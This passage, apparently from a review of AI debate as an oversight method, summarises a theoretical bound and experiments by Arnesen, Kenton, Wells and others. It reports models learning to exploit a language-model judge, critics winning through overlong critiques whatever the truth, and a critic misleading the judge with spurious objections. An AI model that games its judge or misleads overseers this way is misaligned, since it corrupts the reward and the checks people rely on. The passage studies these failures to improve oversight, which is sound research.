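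Together, the two parts imply that training will produce correct answers if it reaches an equilibrium in which Alice chooses her best strategy, given that Bob will respond well to it. If each condition fails on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions, Alice's answer is right with probability above 1 − 5ε. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, Alice is right more than 95 percent of the time if each condition fails on at most 1 question in 25,600.

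This is a substantial theoretical advance, but still some way from a training recipe. With five subclaims per round and the same figures, the formula puts Bob's size at about 10¹⁵ times the length of the question, ignoring an unspecified constant. That is an upper limit, and a much smaller Bob may be good enough. The proof also uses the correct answers to construct Bob, so it shows that he exists but not that training would find him. The last round still depends on accurate human judgement. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

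### Training debaters on a judge's verdict

Experiments have so far used simpler debates with a language model as judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer, and the other defended the most tempting wrong answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, could not read the stories, but the debaters could show it verified quotations. Each debater was rewarded according to how confident the judge would be in its side at the end of the debate.

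After training, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. It did not improve with training when one model argued for an answer unopposed. But showing the judge speeches for both answers, by models that never saw each other's arguments, closed most of the gap in accuracy between a lone advocate and a debate. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from hearing both sides, and less from the replies that a semantics would record as attacks. The judge could also trust the quotations, which made lying harder than it is in most disputes.

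The more recent experiment by Kenton and colleagues is closer to how developers might use debate. Besides the baseline, in which a model learned to exploit its judge on mathematics problems, they trained a version with a critic. One model both wrote the solutions and criticised them, and the judge read the solution and the criticism before voting. If a share r of the votes favoured the solution, the writer role received a reward of r and the critic role received 1 − r, so the two roles had nothing to gain by colluding.

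| Measure | Without an opponent | With a trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues: judge's accuracy during training | no upward trend | rises by 4 points |
| Kenton and colleagues: judge's agreement with the correct answers | falls steadily | stable for much longer |
| Kenton and colleagues: share of correct solutions | peaks at 72.6%, then falls | peaks at 74.7% and holds |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline's peak and the peak of a model rewarded for correct answers. The stability matters more than the extra two points because training no longer has to stop at the right moment. When Kenton and colleagues used a weaker judge, models exploited it sooner, but letting the writer answer the critic offset this.

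The result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) also made solutions more accurate, but that its critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. They attribute the difference partly to easier problems, on which the starting model already did about as well as it could, and to a limit on how long it could reason.

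A critic also needs to know something that the judge does not. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debates about code and logic puzzles without training the debaters. Debate helped only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no difference. This fits the view that debate helps more through what the arguers know than through the structure of the exchange. Results with weak AI judges may also understate what debate could do for people, given the finding stated in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). That paper describes debate as a promising training method, but preventing exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

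None of these experiments rewarded arguers according to a formal semantics. The training systems that did use one also relied on labels, the result of a game or human preferences. The incentives arguers would have if a semantics alone determined their rewards are therefore known only from theory.

Kenton and colleagues' mathematics problems would suit a direct test. Researchers could have a language model decide which statements attack which, use grounded semantics to pick the winner, and measure accuracy against the answer key without letting it affect the reward. A critic could no longer win by making a single argument longer, unless the length misled the model that identifies attacks. It could still win by speaking last, so the test would need a rule for checking final statements. A program could check some of these exactly in mathematics, but in most other subjects a person or a language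 model would have to check them, which would again give the arguers a judge to exploit.
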